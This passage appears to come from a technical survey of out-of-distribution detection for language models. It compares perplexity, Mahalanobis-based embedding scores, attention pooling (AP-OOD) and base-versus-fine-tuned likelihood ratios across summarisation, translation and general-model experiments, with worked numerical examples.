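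They tested the summariser on five other datasets. The near OOD sets were CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom, which draws on 38 news publications. The far OOD sets were Reddit stories, forum threads (ForumSum) and casual chats (SAMSum). To check this division, they measured how many sequences of one to four words each dataset shared with the XSUM training articles. The combined overlap score was 7.3% for new XSUM articles, 6.2% and 5.3% for the two news datasets, and between 1.2% and 2.8% for the other three. The translator's test sets included news, legal texts, medical texts, the Koran, IT texts, subtitles and Reddit comments.

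"In-distribution" means something slightly different for the two models. PEGASUS had general pretraining before it was fine-tuned, so a CNN article is new only relative to the fine-tuning data. The translation model was trained only on WMT15, so that dataset is its whole training distribution.

### Perplexity of the model's output

Ren and colleagues computed perplexity on the summary or translation the model wrote, not on the article or source sentence. A system can therefore compute this score only after generating the output.

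On CNN/Daily Mail the score's AUROC was 0.424, which is worse than guessing. In random pairs of one BBC and one CNN/Daily Mail article, the BBC article was rated less familiar about 58% of the time, although the model had trained on the BBC. The score did better on Newsroom (0.665) and on the far OOD sets (0.800 to 0.909). It was of little use for the translation model, where the AUROC ranged from 0.343 on IT texts to 0.657 on the Koran and was below 0.5 on six of the nine test sets.

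Other translation studies also found that a model's own probabilities differ little between in-domain and out-of-domain text. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), the average log-probability of the translations was −0.440 for in-domain text and −0.445 for out-of-domain text. Results in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022) were more mixed. Sentence probabilities separated clearly different domains about as well as a confidence score that the model had learned to produce, but they did worse on domains that were harder to tell apart.

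One possible remedy is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and researchers can leave it on afterwards and average the results of several runs. In the 2020 experiment this widened the gap to −0.592 against −0.685. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, used a dropout-based measure to detect Dutch sentences given to a translator that expected German. But when Ren and colleagues averaged the perplexity over ten dropout runs, the AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail rose only to 0.497, and the method took ten times the computation.

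### Mahalanobis distance

The alternative is to use the model's embeddings instead of its probabilities. Both models have an encoder, which turns the input into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes the output and also produces one vector per token. Ren and colleagues averaged the encoder's final-layer vectors to get a single input embedding $z$. They averaged the decoder's vectors in the same way to get an output embedding.

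They then fitted a Gaussian (a normal distribution in many dimensions) to the embeddings of training examples. This gives a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The Mahalanobis score of a new embedding is

$$\text{MD}(z)=(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

In one dimension, this is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. The division gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training data vary little, because it is more surprising there. The formula gives the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself.

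The score is also a likelihood in disguise. The negative log-density of a Gaussian is

$$-\log p(z)=\text{constant}+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{MD}(z)$$

so flagging a large distance is the same as flagging a low density, except that the density now describes embeddings instead of text. Likelihood scores can respond to general features of the data that have little to do with the training source, as the previous section described, and this one may do so too. The correction is also the same. Ren and colleagues fitted a second Gaussian to a broad background dataset and subtracted the distance to it:

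$$\text{RMD}(z)=\text{MD}(z)-\text{MD}_0(z)$$

Up to a constant, the relative Mahalanobis distance is twice the log of the ratio of an input's density under the background Gaussian to its density under the training Gaussian. A positive score suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. The background data was C4, a large collection of English web pages, for the summariser and ParaCrawl, a web collection of translated sentences, for the translator.

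Suppose that embeddings have one dimension, that the training data have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the background data have mean 4 and variance 4. An input at $x=1$ has a distance of 1 from the training data and $(1-4)^2/4=2.25$ from the background data, so its relative score is $1-2.25=-1.25$ and it looks in-distribution. An input at $x=4$ has distances of 16 and 0, so its relative score is 16 and it looks OOD.

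The same example shows a weakness of the relative score. An input at $x=-3$ is three standard deviations from the training mean, so its plain Mahalanobis score is 9. Its score against the background is higher, at 12.25, so its relative score is −3.25 and it looks more familiar than the input at $x=1$. Subtracting the background score helps most when unusual inputs lie in the direction of the background data.

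### A classifier on the same embeddings

Since there are now two sets of examples, one can also train a classifier to tell them apart. Ren and colleagues used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the embedding's components, and took the score for "background" as the OOD score. If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of "background" as

$$\log\frac{p(\text{background}\mid z)}{p(\text{training}\mid z)}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{MD}(z)-\text{MD}_0(z)\big]+\text{constant}$$

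The expression in brackets is the relative Mahalanobis distance. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum, which is what logistic regression fits. The relative distance is more flexible than logistic regression because it allows the two sets of data to vary in different ways.

With both variances set to 1 in the earlier example, the relative score becomes $x^2-(x-4)^2=8x-16$, which keeps falling as $x$ decreases. An input at $x=-10$ scores −96, which marks it as strongly in-distribution even though it is ten standard deviations from the training mean. A linear classifier can work very well on OOD inputs that resemble its background data, but it may miss other kinds.

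### Detection results

For the summariser, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
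| Output Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Every embedding score beat perplexity on every dataset. The embedding scores all detected the far OOD sets easily and differed mainly on news. The classifier did best on news, but its scores for near and far OOD inputs largely overlapped. The relative Mahalanobis distance placed the near OOD articles between XSUM and the far OOD sets. This ordering is useful to a system that should accept slightly unusual articles and refuse very unusual ones, or to one that withholds outputs likely to be poor (covered in a later section).

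Plain Mahalanobis distance worked much better on CNN/Daily Mail with output embeddings. Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries, such as irrelevant or repetitive ones, look very different from the reference summaries used to fit the training Gaussian. They fitted the background output Gaussian to summaries the model wrote for C4 pages, partly to capture the defects that appear when the model handles unfamiliar text.

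Relative Mahalanobis distance on the translation model's inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 on the Koran, 0.959 on IT texts and 0.969 on subtitles. It was weaker on medical texts (0.840) and on the three news-related sets (0.798 to 0.866). Using C4 sentences instead of ParaCrawl as the background made little difference to most of these figures.

The method can also help identify which part of a text is unusual. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recomputed the score. In a Newsroom article with embedded tweets, removing the tweets made the article look more familiar, while removing sentences from the main text made it look less familiar.

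Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) found similar results with T5 and BART, two other encoder-decoder models, in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*. In their tests on translation, summarisation and question answering, density-based scores, which include Mahalanobis distance, often beat ensembles of separately trained models.

### Legal text

No method in the paper by Ren and colleagues detected the legal texts as out-of-distribution for the translation model. AUROCs ranged from 0.355 to 0.511, and relative Mahalanobis distance scored lowest. Using C4 sentences as the background lowered its AUROC on inputs further, from 0.389 to 0.269.

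The likely reason is that the legal texts share much of their vocabulary with the translator's training data. Of the distinct words in a sample of the legal texts, 48.8% also occurred in an equally small sample of the training data. The figure was 45.4% for sentences held out from WMT15 and between 31.4% and 40.7% for the other test sets. When Ren and colleagues also counted longer word sequences, the legal texts had the second-highest overlap, after the held-out sentences. They say the overlap may have contributed to the failure, but they did not test this, for example by changing the vocabulary of the legal texts.

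It is also debatable whether this was a failure. The translator's BLEU score, which measures agreement with a human translation, was 53.8 on the legal texts and 41.8 on the held-out sentences. The legal texts therefore came from a different source but were no harder for the model to translate. Flagging them would have been correct under the test's definition, but it would not have helped somebody who wanted good translations.

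In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) found that this problem was wider. In their translation tests, OOD detectors could remove inputs the model translated well and keep ones it translated badly, which lowered the average quality of the remaining translations. They argue that researchers should judge a detector partly by its effect on task performance.

### When one Gaussian does not fit

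Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training embeddings form a single cluster around their mean. Darrin and colleagues concluded that this assumption does not hold for text generation. To see why this could matter, suppose that the embeddings are one-dimensional, with half around −5 and half around 5, and that each half has a variance of 1. The full set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. An ordinary training example at 5 gets a Mahalanobis score of 25/26, or 0.96, while an input at 0, where there are no training data, gets the best possible score, 0.

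The usual solution for classifiers is to fit one Gaussian to each class. Generated text has no obvious classes except perhaps the tokens, and there are far too many distinct tokens to fit a Gaussian to each.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids the assumption by measuring the distance from a new embedding to its $k$-th nearest training embedding, so an input in the gap between two clusters gets a high score. It resembles the learner in the previous section that accepts whatever lies close enough to a training example. Ren and colleagues tested the score with $k=1000$. With input embeddings, its AUROC on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.887, against 0.651 for plain Mahalanobis distance, but it did worse than Mahalanobis distance on the other four datasets. They took the value of $k$ from earlier work and note that it may not suit this task.

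RAINPROOF applies a similar idea to a model's output probabilities, for cases where the embeddings are not available. It averages the model's next-token distributions over an output, then measures how far this average is from the closest of the averages computed for a set of in-distribution inputs. The score uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, whereas perplexity uses only those of the tokens the model wrote.

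### What averaging loses

All the embedding scores described so far start by averaging the token vectors, and different texts can have the same average. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this in AP-OOD with sequences of two tokens, each represented by two numbers. The tokens lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in every in-distribution sequence, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in every OOD sequence. Both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0), so a score computed only from the average can't tell them apart.

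Their method replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which is a weighted average. They begin by rewriting the Mahalanobis score as a sum over $D$ directions, where $D$ is the number of components in an embedding:

$$\text{MD}(\bar z)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(w_j^T\bar z-w_j^T\mu\big)^2$$

Each vector $w_j$ picks out one direction, and together the vectors determine $\Sigma^{-1}$. AP-OOD then lets each $w_j$ choose which tokens to emphasise. For tokens $z_1,\dots,z_S$, it uses the average

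$$\bar z_j=\sum_{s=1}^{S}a_{js}z_s,\qquad a_{js}=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w_j^Tz_s)}{\sum_{r=1}^{S}\exp(\beta\,w_j^Tz_r)}$$

Tokens that point in the direction of $w_j$ get more weight, and $\beta$ controls how much more. The same pooling over all training tokens gives a reference point $\mu_j$ for each direction. The distance is the sum of squared differences $(w_j^T\bar z_j-w_j^T\mu_j)^2$. If $\beta=0$, all tokens have equal weight, and with $D$ directions the score is a Mahalanobis distance again.

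In the toy example, take the single vector $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$. For an in-distribution sequence, the products $w^Tz_s$ are 2 and −2. The first token gets a weight of 0.982 and the second 0.018, so the weighted average of the products is 1.93. For an OOD sequence both products are 0, and so is their average. The reference point is also 1.93, since it comes from in-distribution tokens. The squared distance is therefore about 0 for in-distribution sequences and 3.7 for OOD ones. (In their own version of this toy experiment, Hofmann and colleagues based the weights on distances instead of products, because that works better in two dimensions.)

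To find the vectors for a real model, the researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust $w_1,\dots,w_M$ to reduce the distances of training sequences. Reducing the distances alone would shrink every vector to zero, so they add a term, $-\sum_j\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$, that penalises short vectors. The full method also allows several vectors for each direction.

### How much attention pooling helps

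Hofmann and colleagues repeated the XSUM and WMT15 tests, but they left out ForumSum because it had been retracted, and they dropped the Reddit comments from the translation test. Their main measure was FPR95, which they use to mean the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

On XSUM, using input embeddings, AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for Deep SVDD, the best of the rival methods that learn without OOD examples. Deep SVDD trains a network to map in-distribution data into as small a sphere as possible. The difference was largest on CNN/Daily Mail, where AP-OOD wrongly accepted 12.88% of the articles and Deep SVDD wrongly accepted 74.20%.

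On translation, the average fell only from 77.08% with output perplexity, the best rival, to 70.37% with AP-OOD on output embeddings. At this threshold, AP-OOD still misses about seven in ten OOD sentences on average. Its results ranged from 26.42% on IT texts to 94.22% on one of the news sets. On legal texts it was 88.24%, so attention pooling did not solve that problem either. The conference abstract by Hofmann and colleagues gives slightly different figures, with a fall from 27.77% to 5.91% on XSUM and from 75.19% to 68.13% on translation.

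A further experiment supports the averaging explanation. The method's average FPR95 on XSUM inputs was 58.64% with $\beta=0$, which restores equal weights, and 3.96% with $\beta=0.25$. On CNN/Daily Mail, the hardest dataset, FPR95 rose from 11.07% to 63.31% as $\beta$ increased from 0.25 to 2, although Hofmann and colleagues describe the method as relatively insensitive to $\beta$ in that range.

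The choice of $\beta$ therefore matters. AP-OOD learns its vectors without OOD examples, but the researchers selected $\beta$ and the number of vectors by testing how well each version separated the training source from C4 or ParaCrawl. This selection method requires a suitable background dataset.

Anyone who has OOD examples could also train on them, and then even a simple classifier does better than AP-OOD trained without them. With 10,000 C4 examples, logistic regression on input embeddings reached an average FPR95 of 0.97% on the XSUM task, and AP-OOD reached 0.11%. On translation, with 100,000 ParaCrawl examples, the input figures were 55.29% for logistic regression and 49.40% for AP-OOD. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that such training may not help if the background data differ greatly from the OOD inputs encountered in use.

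A system can compute input scores before it writes anything, which gives them a practical advantage over output perplexity. In one timing test with 32 articles, the encoder took 28 milliseconds, AP-OOD took 6.6 milliseconds and Mahalanobis distance took 0.5 milliseconds, while generating the summaries took about 35 seconds. Hofmann and colleagues also tried AP-OOD on a small general-purpose model trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The next section covers that experiment.

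### Where the two papers disagree

The two papers use the same datasets and largely the same scores, so their AUROCs should be close. Some are, but others are far apart:

| Score | OOD data | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Output perplexity | IT texts | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Output perplexity | Subtitles | 0.36 | 0.91 |
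| Output perplexity | Medical texts | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Output Mahalanobis | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Output Mahalanobis | IT texts | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Input nearest neighbour | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Input classifier | CNN/Daily Mail | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The two papers reach opposite conclusions about perplexity on IT texts and subtitles. In the first, the translation model gave most of these sentences a lower perplexity than it gave familiar ones. In the second, perplexity detected them fairly well. The papers agree much more closely on how the scores that use background data perform on CNN/Daily Mail, which is a reason to trust those results more.

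The set-ups differed in several ways. Ren and colleagues trained their translator for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000 with a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights). For the summariser, Ren and colleagues fitted the training Gaussian to 10,000 examples, while Hofmann and colleagues extracted embeddings from 100,000. Ren and colleagues also fitted the output Gaussian to reference summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues describe their output embeddings as coming from text the decoder generates. Any of these differences might matter, but neither group varied them one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

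Hofmann and colleagues propose that how well perplexity works depends on how many good outputs an input allows. A source sentence tightly constrains its translation, so a well-trained translation model should have low perplexity on familiar input, and high perplexity suggests that the input is unfamiliar. An article, however, has many equally good summaries. If eight first words would do equally well, even a perfect model gives each a probability of only one in eight, however familiar the article is. High perplexity may then reflect the number of good wordings rather than an unfamiliar input. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, as opposed to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data.

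The account fits their results, in which perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.64 on summarisation and 0.72 on translation. It does not fit the earlier results from Ren and colleagues, whose averages on the same test sets work out at 0.71 for summarisation and 0.46 for translation. A constrained task may be necessary for output perplexity to work as a detector, but it is not sufficient, since perplexity did not work with the earlier translation model.

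## Controlled tests on general-purpose language models

The summariser and the translation model each had a narrow training source, so a CNN article or a line of film subtitles was clearly outside it. General-purpose models train on much of the web, so few kinds of text are clearly new to them. One way to test detectors on such a model is to treat its entire training set as in-distribution and look for sources outside it. More often, researchers choose a smaller dataset, such as a collection of newsgroup posts, and test whether the model's scores can separate other text from it. In those tests, the "out-of-distribution" text may well have been in the pretraining data.

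### Pythia and the Pile

Hofmann and colleagues tested against the full training set. They used Pythia-160M, a small model whose training data, the Pile, is public. The Pile combines web pages with books, scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and other sources. As OOD data, they chose posts from the forum 4chan, companies' annual reports, articles about long COVID, clinical notes from a hospital database, and tweets. The model generated nothing in this test, so perplexity here is that of the input text itself. The AUROCs were:

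| Score | 4chan | Annual reports | Long COVID | Clinical notes | Twitter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.483 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.992 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.353 | 0.547 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.979 | 0.678 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.393 | 0.594 | 0.706 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.653 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.556 | 0.641 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.811 | 0.693 |
| AP-OOD | 0.880 | 0.681 | 0.918 | 0.864 | 0.991 | 0.867 |

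Perplexity's results varied widely around its average. With the threshold set to accept 95% of texts from the Pile, perplexity wrongly accepted 3% of the tweets, 65% of the clinical notes and 87% of the annual reports. Annual reports are full of standard legal and accounting phrases, which are probably easy to predict even for a model that hasn't trained on such reports. AP-OOD had the best average, but despite its much higher AUROC, it accepted 88% of the 4chan posts when its threshold was set the same way, compared with 73% for perplexity.

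Perplexity beat Mahalanobis distance here, although Mahalanobis distance was clearly better in the summarisation tests. The main reason is probably that the summariser's perplexity depended partly on how many good summaries an article allows, whereas Pythia's perplexity measures how well it predicts the input text, which is the task it was trained on.

The embedding scores also have a harder task because the Pile mixes so many kinds of text that a single Gaussian fitted to it must be very broad, and unfamiliar text can easily fall inside it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score does not assume a Gaussian and did slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD's better results suggest that averaging the token embeddings also loses useful information. Hofmann and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Their model also had only 160 million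 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

When an organisation has fine-tuned a general model for a particular domain, the fine-tuning data provide a clearer reference. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, apply the likelihood ratio described earlier to this case, using the original model as the background model:

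$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

Fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, should raise the probability of legal text, while the probability of other text should stay the same or fall. A high $S(x)$ therefore suggests that a text comes from outside the fine-tuning domain.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that the best possible test for OOD text would be the ratio of a text's probabilities under the true in-distribution and OOD distributions. The OOD distribution is unknown, and using likelihood alone amounts to guessing that it makes all strings of characters equally likely, although almost all such strings are gibberish. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is a better guess because it approximates human language in general.

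Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, reach the same ratio through Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{in-distribution}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{in-distribution})\,p(\text{in-distribution})}{p(x)}$$

If the tuned model estimates $p(x\mid \text{in-distribution})$ and the base model estimates $p(x)$, the probability that a text is in-distribution is proportional to $1/S(x)$.

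Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In the far OOD tests, the in-distribution data were 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. In the near OOD tests, they held out some types of request from datasets of commands to digital assistants. In the spam tests, they fine-tuned the model on legitimate messages only. The AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model include:

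| Test | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Far: 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Far: 20 Newsgroups against IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Near: ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Near: SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Near: CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Spam: Ling | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| Spam: SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| Spam: SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 |
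| Spam: Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 |

The ratio usually did better, but text length can distort some of these figures. "Likelihood" here is the probability of the whole text, which is not corrected for length as perplexity is, so it favours short texts. Zhang and colleagues attribute the AUROC of 0.008 to this, since the newsgroup posts are much longer than the SST-2 sentences.

The ratio also depends on text length. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of newsgroup text by 0.1 per token and leaves that of film reviews unchanged. A 300-token post then has a log ratio of −30, a 20-token post has −2 and a 20-token film review has 0. A threshold of −10 separates the long post from the review but wrongly flags the short post as OOD. The far OOD tests did not equalise lengths, so the perfect scores may partly reflect length. Dividing the log ratio by the number of tokens would give both posts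 a score of −0.1.

The ratio's main assumption fails in the results for SMS messages and SpamAssassin. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to avoid filters, and the SpamAssassin emails contain long technical headers. The base model gives such text low probability too, so dividing by that probability removes part of the signal. A filter meant to catch gibberish would have the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the background model on spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to at least 0.998 on all four datasets.

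Short questions were harder to detect. The researchers tested whether they could detect questions on other subjects given to MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics. With the MATH dataset as in-distribution data, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214 on reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD and 0.130 on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. So they had the model answer first, because its answers to unfamiliar questions were often strange. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave 30 as its final answer.

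Scoring the answer conditional on the question raised the AUROCs to 0.739 and 0.751. But on the same two datasets, that score gave a legal model AUROCs of only 0.392 and 0.131. Scoring the legal model's answer without the question gave 0.908 and 0.888. Zhang and colleagues favour this version as the most consistent. However, it was close to chance for MetaMath when school mathematics problems were the in-distribution data, at 0.546 and 0.505. No version worked well in every case, and choosing one for a given model requires some OOD questions for testing.

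The ratio also takes more computation than perplexity, because two models have to process every text, and the question-answering version must generate an answer before it can score anything. Memory use need not double, because most of the fine-tuning in these experiments added a small set of weights to an unchanged base model. Ouyang and colleagues used an even lighter method on GPT-2, leaving the model frozen and training only a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text, with about 10 million parameters. The ratio then compares the text's probability with and without the prefix. Its AUROC for separating business reviews from film reviews was 0.993, against 0.889 for the perplexity of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. On unfamiliar requests in CLINC150, the gain was smaller, from 0.907 to 0.928.

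### Embeddings before and after fine-tuning

Embedding scores may not need fine-tuning. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) computed Mahalanobis distances in the embeddings of RoBERTa, a general-purpose encoder from 2019, without further training. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, the AUROC was at least 0.990 on each of seven other datasets. Texts from each source formed their own cluster before any fine-tuning.

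Fine-tuning RoBERTa to sort the posts by topic made detection worse. On RTE, a dataset of paired sentences for testing logical inference, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.945. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to a change in the embeddings. Before fine-tuning, all the newsgroup posts lie in one compact cluster, away from other datasets. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into separate ones for each topic, and unfamiliar texts end up in the spaces between them. Detection worsened with more training. In one version, the AUROC on RTE fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

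Fine-tuning instead improved detection when the OOD texts came from the same dataset but belonged to unseen classes. With some news categories as in-distribution and the rest as OOD, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.550 before fine-tuning to 0.877 after. News stories of all categories overlap in the pretrained embeddings, and fine-tuning teaches the model to separate them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found the same trade-off across eight pairs of datasets:

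| Score | New source or style | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis, after fine-tuning | 0.723 | 0.885 |
| Perplexity under a fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.743 | 0.610 |

Perplexity performed much worse than the better Mahalanobis score in both columns, unlike in the Pythia test. This fits the idea that distances work well when the reference data are narrow and badly when they are as broad as the Pile, although the two tests also used different models.

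Chen and colleagues propose that fine-tuning erases general features of a text that do not matter for the task. To test this, they tried to predict sentence length, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, from the embeddings at different stages of fine-tuning. Both predictions became less accurate as detection got worse. Methods that preserve more of the original features also reduced the damage to detection. For new sources and styles, a detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution texts wrongly accepted 81% of OOD texts after ordinary fine-tuning, 60% after the most effective of these methods, and 30% with the original model. Their solution is to standardise and average the distances from the original and fine-tuned models.

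The kind of fine-tuning also affects detection. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* compared two ways of training LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, to classify text. Adding a separate classifier led to overfitting and worse detection, as with RoBERTa. Training the model to write the class name as text harmed detection much less. The classes still formed separate clusters, but the out-of-distribution texts stayed outside them.

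### Cosine distance on LLaMA

The same study tested LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. It used the embedding of a text's last token and compared Mahalanobis distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. Without fine-tuning, both scores had AUROCs of at least 0.990 on far OOD data at every model size. On unseen types of banking request, the AUROC for cosine distance rose from 0.891 with the smallest model to 0.956 with the largest. On travel requests it rose from 0.887 to 0.976.

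On frozen models, cosine distance and Mahalanobis distance were roughly tied, and Mahalanobis distance did better in several of the tests, although the paper concludes that cosine distance is the best detector. Cosine distance was clearly better when there were few examples. When the model was fine-tuned on five examples per class and the detector had equally few reference examples, the AUROC on banking requests was 0.962 for cosine distance and 0.863 for Mahalanobis distance. With one example per class, the figures were 0.905 and 0.500. Mahalanobis distance needs a covariance matrix, which can't be estimated reliably from a handful of embeddings with thousands of components.

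The explanation offered in the paper is that LLaMA's embeddings spread more evenly in different directions. It measures unevenness by the average cosine similarity between the embeddings $z_i$ of $n$ different sentences:

$$\text{anisotropy}=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(z_i,z_j)\right|$$

A value near 1 means that all embeddings point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means that their directions largely cancel out. On CLINC150 the value was 0.47 for the smallest LLaMA model and 0.999 for a large version of RoBERTa.

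The wider spread of LLaMA's embeddings may help cosine distance, but the paper's results suggest that it is not essential. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.998 on both frozen models, even though RoBERTa's embeddings were closely bunched. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so very small differences in angle can be enough. LLaMA did better on SST-2, with 0.990 to RoBERTa's 0.919, but the two models differ in much more than the spread of their embeddings.

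### Topic, format and length

Most of these experiments compare two whole datasets, which usually differ in many ways at once. Chen and colleagues point out that the IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and the SST-2 reviews average 19. A program that counted words could separate most of them without a language model. An AUROC near 1 on such a pair therefore doesn't show that the score measures familiarity.

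*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows how much text length can affect detection scores. It compares normal and anomalous texts of similar length, mainly using Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose model. One score, based on how token representations spread and drift across the model's layers, had an AUROC of 0.919 for detecting spam, but this fell to 0.530, barely better than guessing, after length matching. Another score fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, and a third rose from 0.528 to 0.805, so length can also hide a useful signal. One of the spam comparisons kept only 30% of the messages after matching, so its result applies only to the lengths that spam and normal messages share.

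Saghir also computed a Mahalanobis distance from nine features that describe how a text's representation changes from layer to layer. Even when hateful and ordinary tweets were matched for length, this distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, so it tended to rank the hateful tweets as more normal. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the same features had an AUROC of 0.644, so the features did contain some information about the difference.

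The reason is similar to the one for the house numbers in the image experiments. For a group of texts with mean $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from reference data with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ is

$$(\nu-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

The first term is the distance of the group's centre and the second is its spread. In one dimension, suppose normal texts have mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalous texts have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The average squared distance is 1 for the normal texts and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the anomalous ones. The hateful tweets also had a more distant centre and a smaller spread.

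The ranking was also below chance on a separate collection of toxic comments, with an AUROC of 0.467, and on ironic tweets, with 0.435. In ten other comparisons, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. Saghir's models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

Differences in format can distort results as easily as differences in length. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used the open model OLMo 2 to study the related question of whether one can tell that a particular document was in a model's training data. In one comparison, the training documents came from LaTeX source files and the non-training documents came from PDFs. A control model, used as a placebo test, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84 because of their format. Among documents in the same format, the AUROC was 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF.

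Training on a document can have only a small effect on its perplexity. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), training once on ordinary documents changed their log-probability per token by an average of 0.018 to 0.026, which corresponds to a change in perplexity of about 2% or 3%. Differences in subject, style or layout can easily change perplexity by more than that. The tweets in the Pythia test, for example, may have had high perplexity partly because they are short and give the model little context for its predictions.

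The same difficulty arises in research on detecting machine-written text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation frequency, with no access to the words themselves. Its F1 score, averaged over the classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997 across the benchmarks tested. The paper distinguishes artifacts of data preparation from real differences in style, which a detector may legitimately use.

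A real difference between two datasets may still be unsuitable for filtering prompts. Legitimate users of a general assistant send one-line questions, computer code and pasted contracts, which differ in topic, format and length at least as much as newsgroup posts differ from film reviews. A detector that relies on such differences could separate two datasets almost perfectly and still flag many ordinary prompts.

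## Correlation studies of perplexity, training coverage and model errors

A perplexity threshold could be useful because high perplexity might indicate that a model has seen little text like the prompt, or that it is likely to perform badly on it. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a model can fail on familiar kinds of text and perform well on rare ones.

### Perplexity and counts in the training data

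Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, checked the link with training coverage on OLMo 7B Instruct, an open model whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public. They took a dataset of simple true and false statements, both in its original form and in altered forms, such as with typing errors. For each statement, they looked up how often its 6-grams (sequences of six tokens) occur in Dolma. If a statement has $m$ such sequences and $c(g_i)$ is the count of the $i$-th, its coverage score is

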